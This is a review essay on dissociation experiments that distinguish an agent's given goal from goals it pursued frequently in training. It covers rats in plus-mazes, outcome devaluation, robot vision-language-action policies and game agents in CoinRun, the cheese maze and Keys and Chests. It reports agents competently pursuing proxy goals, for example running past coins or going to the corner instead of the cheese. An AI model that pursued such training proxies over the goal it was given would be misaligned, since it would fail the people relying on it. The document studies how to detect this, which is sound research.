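# Dissociation designs that set held-out goals against frequent training goals

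## What a dissociation design tests, and the terms it needs

A dissociation design is an experiment that shows which of two goals an agent pursues. The experimenter builds a situation in which the two goals require different actions, and records which actions the agent takes. Psychologists have used the method on rats in mazes. Machine-learning researchers use it on game agents, robots and language models, mostly to check whether a system does what someone asked or only what it did most often in training.

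A robot is trained to fetch items from a stockroom with two shelves. In nearly all of its training, the requested item is on the right-hand shelf, and the robot becomes good at bringing it. If someone then asks for an item on the left and the robot goes left, it has acted on the request. If it goes right and smoothly delivers whatever is there, it has still behaved competently, but it has repeated its training. Nobody could have predicted from its training record which it would do, because fetching the requested item had almost always meant going to the right-hand shelf.

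### Why success in training leaves the goal open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formalize this ambiguity. In a world with finitely many states, they write a goal as a vector θ that assigns a reward to each state. They split the states into S_train, which the agent visited in training, and S_ood ("out of distribution"), which it did not. The training-compatible goal set, G_T, contains every θ for which the trained agent's action in each state of S_train has the highest expected reward. Behaviour in training cannot rule out any goal in this set. For an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level, G_T includes goals that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end.

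The set is large because the definition barely constrains rewards on S_ood. Krakovna and Kramar point out that shuffling rewards among unvisited states still gives a member of G_T. Strictly, this requires the unvisited states to be unreachable during training. Otherwise, moving a large reward to a reachable state could make a detour worthwhile, and the agent's actual action would no longer be the best. The stockroom robot meets this condition if it never had a left-shelf request during training, because the request arrives before the robot moves and no movement turns one request into another.

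Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the set, and list this among their simplifications. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the choice to inductive biases (the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. These arguments show only what training may produce, so finding out which goal a particular agent has acquired requires testing it in a situation where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

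### Goals as inputs, and the goals that training favours

The stockroom robot has a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that it receives its goal as an input and should act differently when that input changes. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) uses the usual notation, π(a | o, g), for the probability of action a given the observation o and the goal g. The idea goes back at least to Schmidhuber and Huber's work of 1990 and 1991, which used extra input patterns to encode the task to perform next. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes that work as the first of its kind. The goal can be a coordinate, an image or a sentence. *MuST* (2025), on robot manipulation, allows either a goal image or a written instruction. In the standard training set-up, described in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), the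 program samples a goal at the start of each episode and the agent acts on it until the episode ends. Part of the appeal is that a deep network that takes goals as inputs might generalise to goals it was not trained on.

Nothing in the notation forces g to matter, though. A network that produces the same action for every g still fits the formula. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, work this out for vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They contrast a grounded policy, which finds in the current scene the thing that the instruction refers to, with a lookup policy, which matches the instruction to the nearest one in training and reproduces the behaviour that went with it. Both can fit the demonstrations when

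H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0.

Here H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the task T that remains given the instruction ℓ or the scene s. If both values are near zero, either cue alone usually identifies the familiar task. A policy can then score well using only the instruction or only the current scene.

The frequent goal, or default goal, is the one that appears most often with a given scene, place or cue in training. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the case of scenes in *When Vision Overrides Language*. A scene o permits a set of feasible tasks L_o, but demonstrations usually cover only a small part of that set. The scene becomes strongly associated with those tasks, and the policy may favour them regardless of the instruction.

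A goal is frequent only relative to some context, such as a scene, and suites within the same benchmark can differ in how closely scenes and goals are linked. LIBERO, a simulated table-top manipulation benchmark, has a suite called Goal in which ten tasks share one scene, so the scene doesn't make any task more likely than the others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that in LIBERO's Object suite, each target has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, so the layout predicts the task without the instruction.

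Some agents in this literature, including rats and most game agents, receive no goal input. For these agents, "the given goal" means the goal that the experimenter's reward defines.

### Agreement, conflict and what "held-out" means

In an agreement trial the same actions serve the given goal and the frequent goal. In a conflict trial the two require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same division among game levels and calls them non-distinguishing and distinguishing. Chen and colleagues have an indicator for robot tasks that does nearly the same work. Let a*(s, ℓ) stand for the action that instruction ℓ requires in scene s. When the experimenter changes the pair to (s′, ℓ′), the indicator is

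Δ_a = 1 if a*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a*(s, ℓ), and 0 otherwise.

Paraphrasing an instruction gives Δ_a = 0, so a policy can pass by doing exactly what it did before. If two objects swap positions, Δ_a = 1 and the policy must act differently to succeed. A robustness score that averages over both kinds of change can be fairly high even when the policy fails most of the trials that test its goal.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agreement trial can hide. In a VLA called π0.5, the researchers blocked the route by which the instruction affects movement without passing through the image. With the object in its training place, the arm still reached it in 199 of 200 runs, so the route looked dispensable. When the object had been moved, blocking the route raised the number of runs in which the arm reached it from 29 to 64 out of 200. The route had been directing the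 arm towards the training place, but this didn't show while the object was there, because the visual search for the object led to the same spot.

A conflict trial usually sets the frequent goal against a held-out goal, one that training left out. Researchers use "held-out" and "unseen" for at least three different degrees of absence:

- Rare in training. The goal did occur in this setting, but seldom. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, trained some agents with the coin in a random place in 2% of levels.
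- Familiar, but never paired with this scene. The agent has met the object or carried out the task elsewhere. LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues built, includes instructions of nearly this kind, whose targets had so far stood in the background while the robot handled something else.
- Never trained at all. Another LIBERO-CF suite uses objects absent from fine-tuning, the last round of training on robot demonstrations.

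What a failure means depends on how much the agent saw of the goal in training. If the goal was rare, the training data still contained evidence against "always go right". In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, the few states with that goal belong to S_train, so an agent that went left in them cannot have "always go right" as its goal. However, an agent that ignored them lost little reward. If the goal is familiar from other scenes, the agent probably has the skill, and a failure suggests that this scene draws it to the usual goal. The evidence for this is weaker if the goal is a background object that the robot has seen but never grasped. If training never included the goal, the agent may be unable to recognise or handle it, so going to the usual place proves much less. The stage of training also matters because, as Fang and colleagues note, a task missing from fine-tuning may still have appeared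 in the much larger pretraining data.

### Four outcomes

A success rate divides conflict trials into passes and failures, so it merges failures that a dissociation design has to keep apart. Sorting trials by the goal the agent reached requires at least four classes.

| Outcome | What the agent does | The robot asked for an item on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful outcome | Reaches, or commits to, the given goal | Takes the requested item from the left-hand shelf |
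| Default outcome | Competently reaches, or commits to, the frequent goal | Takes an item from the right-hand shelf |
| Other-goal outcome | Competently reaches a third goal | Takes a different item from the left-hand shelf |
| Capability failure | Reaches no goal; gets stuck, dies or acts incoherently | Halts between the shelves |

The experimenter needs to decide beforehand what counts as "commits to." Zhang and colleagues record where the gripper first closes. Fang and colleagues count contact with the named object separately from task completion, so an arm that grasps the right object and then drops it still counts as having followed the instruction. Some runs are still hard to classify, and Chen and colleagues needed a label for hybrids, which join parts of two trained tasks.

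The most important distinction is between the default outcome and capability failure. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) frames it as whether a robot that misses a newly assigned target is unable to manipulate it or is ignoring the new instruction. In AI safety, competent pursuit of the wrong goal is usually called goal misgeneralization, and its definitions differ on whether the agent must be capable of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent act in a goal-directed way while earning low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, which they provisionally define as needing only quick tuning to perform it well, compared with learning it from scratch. The stricter definition is better for a dissociation test, because an agent that cannot reach the left-hand shelf has not chosen between the shelves. Neither definition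 requires the goal to be explicitly represented inside the network. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour amounts to performing the corresponding task well, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

When a goal-conditioned policy receives unfamiliar goals and mostly produces default outcomes, the pattern is default-goal collapse.

### The coloured spheres

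Shah and colleagues give an example in which the same agent produces a capability failure and a default outcome. In a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order chosen at random for each episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one, and it can observe the reward it has just received. During training, an expert bot was often present, visiting the spheres in the right order and leaving at a random point. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it left. The agent got no reward for following the bot as such, though its training included a side task of predicting the bot's relative position. The given goal was therefore to visit the spheres in the correct order, and the frequent goal was to go where the partner goes. Every episode with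 an expert partner was an agreement trial.

Shah and colleagues then changed the test in two ways. When they flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next, and its reward kept falling further below zero. Over 100 random seeds it scored far worse than a random policy. This is a default outcome, and it was worse than standing still, which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

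They also describe the run they wanted. The agent follows the anti-expert to the first two spheres, receives a negative reward on entering the second, then stops following it and explores until it finds the right order. This faithful run begins with the same moves as the default one. Even in a conflict trial, the early steps may serve both goals, so an experimenter who scored the episode at the second sphere couldn't tell which goal the agent was pursuing.

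The experiment provides weaker evidence of what the agent could have done than of what it did. Shah and colleagues list two capabilities for this agent, crossing the environment and imitating another agent. They do not list working out an order alone, which the intended run requires. Testing for that ability takes a competence control, a matched trial without the misleading partner, just as the comparison with a random policy supplies a base rate for accidental success.

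The spheres are an early result from one agent in a toy world, and are most useful for illustrating the terms. More recently, Brown and Young (2026) mapped such preferences systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained maze agents on more than 100 sequences of one or two goals, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either, within 200 steps. Although the test objects included shapes that no agent had met in training, preferences were mostly consistent. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs kept back for checking. Agents also kept some preference for features of the first goal after training on the second, so an experimenter cannot assume that an agent will fall back on the goal it was trained on last.

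### Ways to build a conflict

Experimenters have four main ways to make the two goals disagree:

- Move the goal. The target always stood in one place during training, and the experimenter puts it somewhere else. Starting the agent from another side does similar work, because it changes the direction of the goal while the surroundings stay put.
- Change the instruction in a fixed scene. The robot sees a familiar table and reads a request for something that the table did not use to call for. LIBERO-CF works this way.
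- Change the scene under a fixed instruction. The request stays word for word the same, but the object it names has traded places with another.
- Reverse a cue. A signal that used to point to the right action now points to the wrong one, as the anti-expert does.

The agent must be able to perceive the change that creates the conflict. Chen and colleagues had this problem with extra training data they made by mirroring table-top scenes front to back. The mirroring changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in much the same parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. A test with the same flaw would penalise a policy for missing a difference that its camera barely showed.

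The choice among the four also limits what a default outcome can show about its cause. Suppose an experimenter swaps two objects, keeps the instruction, and the arm goes to the old place. The familiar scene may have drawn it there, or the instruction may have led it to where the named object stood in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second test that keeps the scene unchanged but asks for a different object in it, one that stood elsewhere in training. An arm controlled by the scene goes to the location of the original task, an arm that retrieves a place from the instruction goes to where the newly named object stood in training, and an arm that uses the camera image goes to where the object is now. Of the six VLAs they tested, three followed the scene and three mostly followed the instruction to the remembered place.

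## Rats trained to one arm of a maze and started from the other side

In the 1940s psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it runs through a maze to food. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces the dispute to two theories. Clark Hull held that the rat acquires habits, or links between a stimulus and a response, so that arriving at the junction triggers a right turn. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns how its surroundings are laid out and expects food at a certain place. Both theories predict the same run in an ordinary maze, but their predictions differ when the rat starts from the other side.

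The apparatus is a plus-maze, four arms that meet at a central choice point. The test has four steps:

1. During training, the experimenter always places the rat in the north arm and the food in the west arm, and blocks the south arm. The rat runs south to the choice point, turns right and finds the food.
2. The experimenter repeats this for days. Each run is an agreement trial, since a rat heading for the food's place and a rat repeating a right turn move identically.
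3. On the probe trial, the rat starts from the south arm. It reaches the choice point running north, so the food's place is now on its left.
4. The experimenter records which arm the rat enters. If it turns left into the west arm, it counts as a place learner. If it turns right into the east arm, it counts as a response learner.

Going west is the faithful outcome here, because the reward defined food in the west arm as the goal. Going east is only loosely a default outcome. Training never put food in the east arm, so a rat that ends up there has repeated a movement rather than reached a rival goal. The scoring also does little to identify capability failures, because a confused rat still enters one arm or the other, and about half of confused rats would count as place learners by chance. One probe is therefore weak evidence about one rat, and the result depends on how far a whole group departs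 from an even split.

### Place, turn or direction

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in spatial learning. II*, ran the experiment that began this work, but they compared two training tasks and did not use the probe. Rats in both groups started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite arm. For the place group, the food stayed in one arm. For the response group, it moved so that a right turn always led to it. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, reports that every rat in the place group achieved ten correct runs in a row, but only three of the eight rats in the response group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats learn places more readily than turns. However, only one of the two rules worked in each task, so the result doesn't show which rule a rat follows when both have worked.

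Blodgett and McCutchan kept the start and the food in the same places, put a single reflective disc outside the maze in otherwise uniform surroundings, and moved the disc to the opposite side of the room on the probe trial. Most rats still made their usual turn. Goodman points out that running towards a single disc could itself be a habit, which is why later experimenters put many objects around the maze and moved the rat's starting point instead. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the conflicting results and concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they can perceive, rather than being place learners or response learners by nature. They tended to learn the place when the surroundings had many visible landmarks and the turn when the surroundings were bare.

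Blodgett and his colleagues raised a further objection in 1949 that also applies to the opposite-start probe. A rat that starts from the south and enters the west arm may be heading for a place, but it may also be running west, as it did throughout training. Whyte, who tested rats in a water-filled maze, describes three changes that help separate turn, place and direction. Starting the rat from the opposite arm separates turn from both place and direction. Shifting the whole maze sideways, so that the old position of the food is at the end of the other arm, separates place from turn and direction. Doing both at once separates direction from place and turn. In her experiment with 33 rats, using direction or turn was more common than using place.

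Shifting the maze can fail for a different reason. Whyte reports that when Skinner and colleagues moved a maze left or right between training trials, most rats never learned to go to a fixed place. Skinner and colleagues suspected that the views from the two positions overlapped too much for a rat to notice that it had started somewhere new. When they rotated the maze instead, rats learned the place task as quickly as the turn and direction tasks. The mirrored robot scenes of Chen and colleagues had a defect similar to that of the shifted maze.

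### What longer training changed

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats the opposite-start probe twice. The rats ran four training trials a day for 14 days, with the first probe on day 8, after 28 trials, and the second on day 16, after 56. Three minutes before each probe, the researchers injected either saline or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences the tissue it reaches, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Earlier research had linked the hippocampus to memory for places and the caudate nucleus to habits.

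| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the food's place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the food's place | Went to the food's place |

As training went on, the saline rats switched from going to the food's place to repeating the trained turn. After the same amount of training, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus still went to the food's place on day 16. They must have remembered where the food had been, and Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes the injection as unmasking that memory. So a rat that repeats its turn may still be able to go to the place, and the probe shows only which behaviour is dominant at the time. Silencing the hippocampus on day 8 left rats with no preference, which suggests the turn was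 not yet strong enough to take over.

Whether rats go to the place or repeat the turn depends on more than the amount of training. In a later experiment, Packard injected glutamate, a neurotransmitter, after early training sessions. Most rats that received it in the hippocampus still went to the place on day 16, and most that received it in the caudate nucleus were already repeating the turn on day 8. Goodman reports that giving rats a working-memory problem during training can also keep them from switching to the turn. Rats in water mazes often show no early preference for the place, or start by repeating the turn, possibly because swimming is stressful.

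Small groups make the timing of the switch hard to determine. In an experiment summarised by Whyte, Chang and Gold gave rats a probe after every 20 trials, up to 100. Five of the six rats went to the place on the first probe, and the trend reversed on all the later ones. The first result is weak on its own, since five or more of six rats choosing at random would go to the place about 11% of the time.

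### Making the food unattractive

The plus-maze probe shows what steers a rat, but not whether the rat runs because it wants the food. Outcome devaluation tests this by changing how much the animal wants the reward and checking whether its behaviour changes too. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food and the researchers then paired the food with illness. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure. The experimenter lowers the food's value while the rat is away from the lever, either by pairing the food with nausea or by letting the rat eat its fill in its home cage, then returns the rat to the lever and counts how often it presses. If the rat presses less than it would for a food it still wants,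 it must know that pressing brings this food and be acting on how much it wants the food now.

The test delivers no food, because food would teach the rat something new. A rat that pressed out of habit and got a pellet it found disgusting would soon press less, since the unpleasant result would weaken the habit directly. The experimenter could not then distinguish it from a rat that had held back because it anticipated the pellet. Without food, the effect of devaluation has to come from what the rat already knew. But unrewarded pressing fades anyway, so the test has to be short and needs a comparison with a reward that has kept its value.

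After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food that has been devalued. Adams varied the amount of training in work published in 1982, and the standard finding became that extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Researchers define this persistence as habit. Rescorla and Colwill soon disputed the finding even for rats, reporting the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985).

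### Reasons other than habit

An animal that keeps responding after its reward is devalued may be acting out of habit, but the simplest alternative is that it still wants the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Long training may make this error more likely, because a rat that has pressed the lever more has also eaten more of the food while hungry, so one bout of illness may do less to put it off the food.

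A change of surroundings could mislead in the same way. A rat that became ill in its home cage may refuse the pellets there but still want them in the chamber with the lever. An experimenter can check for both problems by offering the food in the test chamber after the test. If the rat refuses it, the devaluation worked and carried over to the new setting, so neither problem explains persistent pressing. If the rat eats it, the pressing is not evidence of habit.

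Researchers have struggled to produce the overtraining effect in people. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, they knew of only one experiment that had found it. In that experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, participants pressed keys for snacks, and those who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one. De Wit and colleagues failed to find the effect in five experiments of their own.

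The first of the five experiments used electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned 74 students of a shock to the left wrist, which they could cancel by pressing a left foot pedal in time. A rectangle on the right worked the same way for the right wrist, and one in the centre meant that no shock was coming. One group of 36 had two training trials with each rectangle, and the other group of 38 had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told participants this wrist was safe, and ran nine test trials. No shocks came to either wrist during the test, but participants believed the connected wrist was still at risk. The group with more training did not press the pedal for the safe wrist more than the other group, as would be expected if the extra training had created a habit.

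Participants had only 33 trials with each warning, far less practice than goes into an everyday habit, so this experiment can't show that repetition never creates habits in people. But de Wit and colleagues also tried twice to replicate the snack experiment's result and failed both times. They aimed for at least 24 people per group, compared with 15 and 16 in the original, and estimated that this gave them roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half as large as the one Tricomi and colleagues had found.

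Weak devaluation could hide a real effect of training as well as create a false one. If participants in both groups still wanted the outcome, both would keep responding and look equally habitual. De Wit and colleagues therefore asked the students afterwards how sure they were that the disconnected shock would not come. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tested for habits without making the reward unattractive, by reversing the effect of the action so that responding prevented the reward. This test did not detect habits in people after extended training either, so poor devaluation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

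People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have kept responding for devalued outcomes more than healthy volunteers have. Some researchers attributed this to strong habits, but De Wit and colleagues point out that weak goal-directed control would produce the same score. Training did not increase persistence in their human experiments, which supports the second explanation because a measure of habit strength should rise with practice.

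### Both tests on a simulated rat

Researchers have also applied these tests to artificial agents, as a way of modelling the rat brain. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, built a reinforcement-learning agent that values its moves in two ways. One component, which stands for the part of the brain that includes the caudate nucleus, stores a value for each action, given where landmarks are relative to the agent. It can revise a value only by taking the action again. The other component, which stands for the hippocampus, learns a successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each place from where it is now:

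M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later visits less weight, and the indicator 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 when the agent is at s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The agent stores the reward R(s′) at each place separately, and the value of a position is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all places s′.

Suppose the agent is one step from food worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Both components assign the move to the food a value of 0.9. If the food then becomes worthless, the second component sets R to 0 and its value for the move drops to 0 at once. The first component keeps its stored value of 0.9 until the agent makes the move and gets no reward.

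The agent gives more weight to whichever component has recently made smaller prediction errors. In the simulated plus-maze, the hippocampal component was more reliable at first because the agent had explored the maze before any reward appeared, so the agent went to the food's location on early probes. With more training, the stored action values became accurate and the agent switched to repeating its turn. Partly disabling either component reproduced the effects of lidocaine. The switch also depended on a bias that Geerts and colleagues had built in, which favoured the component that needs less computation. The simulation therefore shows one way that longer training could produce the switch, but it isn't independent evidence that rats switch for this reason.

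Kosaki and colleagues trained rats in the plus-maze, let them eat their fill of the reward food, and then ran the opposite-start probe. The sated rats shifted from going to the food's place to repeating the trained turn, while rats with hippocampal damage favoured the turn whether or not they had eaten. Geerts and colleagues also simulated this experiment and found the same behaviour in their agents. They interpret the shift as a change from a strategy that depends on the food's value to one that doesn't. But the rats could choose between only two arms, so a rat avoiding the place of a food it no longer wanted would end up in the same arm as a rat repeating its turn. Leaving the arm straight ahead open would help to distinguish these explanations, because a rat avoiding the food could go there, while one repeating its turn would still end up in the side arm.

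## Game agents tested after the coin or the cheese is moved

Langosco and colleagues trained game agents with the reward in one place, moved the reward, and recorded where the agents went. Psychologists had done the same with rats. Like the rats, the agents received a reward but no stated goal.

The games are modified versions of ones in Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates every level. An agent that trains on 100,000 different levels can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. It has to play competently in new levels before its choice of destination is evidence of its goal. The agents were small networks that received only the current screen as input and had no memory of earlier ones.

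### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents perform on unfamiliar levels. The agent's character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

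Langosco and colleagues kept the coin at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event. For the test, they put the coin in a random place the character could reach. The agent avoided obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They scored two kinds of failure separately:

- Capability failure: the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. They measured this on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end.
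- Default outcome: the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured this on the test levels, where the coin was in a random place.

The two rates come from different levels, so they are not fractions of the same set of trials. A low capability failure rate shows that the agent could play CoinRun, but not how often it died in the test levels.

In slides about the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. This disturbs what the agent sees but, unlike moving the coin, does not set one goal against another.

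### Coins collected by accident

The coin often lies on or near the route to the end, and taking it finishes the level, so an agent that hits the coin by chance gets the same recorded result as one that seeks it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show how common such accidents are in *CoinRun*. Their simple script, which moves right and sometimes angles up or down at random, collected the coin in 55.5% of test levels. An agent trained as Langosco and colleagues describe collected it in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. Given the script's result, that figure alone doesn't show that the agent pursues the coin.

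The script gives a crude base rate because it does nothing to survive. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues used a base rate closer to the behaviour they were testing. They made the coin invisible and measured how often an agent would have run into it anyway.

Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this coin-blind agent would. So the visible coin probably affected their behavior, and "ignores the coin" is only roughly true. The agents may have been weakly attracted to coins, since a coin was on the screen every time they earned a reward. Or any unexpected object might change where the character jumps. Replacing the coin with another harmless object would help separate these explanations.

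Deaths could also affect the comparison, because a default outcome requires the agent to reach the end. An agent that died more often when the coin was visible would produce fewer default outcomes without collecting more coins. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to report deaths and coins collected on the same test levels.

### When 2% of the coins are somewhere else

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Default outcomes became much rarer when 2% of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced them further.

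The paper gives these rates in a chart, without exact figures in the text. An earlier account by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, has a similar chart, and the researcher Adam Shimi commented that 2% random coins had cut the failures to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures became more common as the share of random coins rose, which a plain success rate would not have shown. He guessed that a few random coins teach an agent that going right is not enough before it has learned to do anything else competently.

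Moving the coin in only 2% of levels can make such a difference because an agent that learns to seek coins gains reward in those levels and loses nothing in the other 98%. The agent still has to learn how to reach a displaced coin, which may be harder than learning to go right.

The result also limits what the original test shows about ordinary training. Langosco and colleagues had put the coin at the end of every training level, and a small departure from that arrangement changed the outcome considerably. Shah and colleagues similarly note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens unintentionally.

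### Going right or reaching the wall

The coin had always stood beside a wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have learned to reach that wall or just to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, which showed that it had learned a direction, like the rats that kept running west when Whyte moved their maze.

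The network that chose these moves had two outputs. The actor picked the next action, and the critic estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

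When the wall was permeable, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept going. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there. Neither the critic nor the actor had learned the value of the coin, and each had learned a different substitute for it.

jbkjr and Langosco had looked inside a CoinRun agent before, using a model that other researchers had trained and published. In the familiar levels, the model's critic seemed to respond favourably to the coin, but once the coin had moved it generally did not. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original analysis of that model, pointed out a flaw in the comparison. The model had learned on the first version of CoinRun, whereas the test levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. The coin's position was therefore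 not the only thing that had changed.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a maze test of this kind in 2020, and Langosco and colleagues built a version of it. A mouse had to find cheese in a randomly generated maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, but it could be anywhere in the test. The mouse navigated the new mazes well but went to the corner.

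Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a region in that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner no longer reliably earned the reward.

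The layout of the mazes may explain this result. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so when the cheese is within a few squares of the top right corner, the routes to the cheese and the corner are nearly the same. Training then rewards turning towards the cheese once the mouse is close to the corner, but seldom includes mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. In CoinRun, by contrast, a randomly placed coin could be anywhere in the level. The two games are too different to compare directly, but the location of the exceptions probably matters as well as their number.

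An agent might miss the cheese because it can't find its way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which rebuilt this test to compare ways of choosing training levels, checked for this by also scoring agents on reaching the corner. This second score was not used in training. When agents scored low on the cheese, they scored high on the corner, so they could still navigate and were going to the corner by default.

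### A yellow gem or a red line

CoinRun and the first maze set an object against a place. Langosco and colleagues built a second maze test in which location could not help. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places, then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, after they excluded runs in which it had to cross the line to get there. With that many runs, the uncertainty range from chance alone is roughly 82% to 94%.

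The agent clearly followed colour more than shape here. It had been rewarded only for reaching yellow lines, so whether going to the gem was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow objects. The test measures which feature the agent had come to rely on. jbkjr and Langosco had found the same preference with other objects. Their agent, trained to find a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

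In later work by Brown and Young, maze agents were trained on goals that combined three colours with four shapes. Shape tended to influence the agents more than colour did, which does not support a general rule that such agents follow colour. Crosses attracted the agents most strongly and black least. The yellow gem result came from pairing one colour with a few shapes, and a different pairing could have given a different result.

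Brown and Young also found that two successive training goals interact when they share a feature. If both goals were the same colour, for example, the agent came to value that colour more strongly and learned to value the second goal's shape less than it otherwise would have.

### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues based their last game, Keys and Chests, on a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on keys did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it left the remaining chests closed and tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays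 in a corner of the screen.

The two goals conflict less clearly than in the other games because the agent needs some keys for either goal, so only the surplus keys distinguish them. jbkjr and Langosco described the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Such an agent would still get the full reward, but later.

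*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also reports that the wrong goal is hard to define for this game. It uses the average number of keys the agent carries as its measure. The test levels that separate the goals have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys has collected too many.

### Where the routes to cheese and corner part

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines when a maze agent goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner. The agent was one of those that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and during its training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares of the maze.

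These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. The paths to the cheese and the corner usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square and the run is an agreement trial. Keeping only the mazes with a decision square leaves the conflict trials and should remove most of the accidental successes that complicate CoinRun, because the mouse has to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese.

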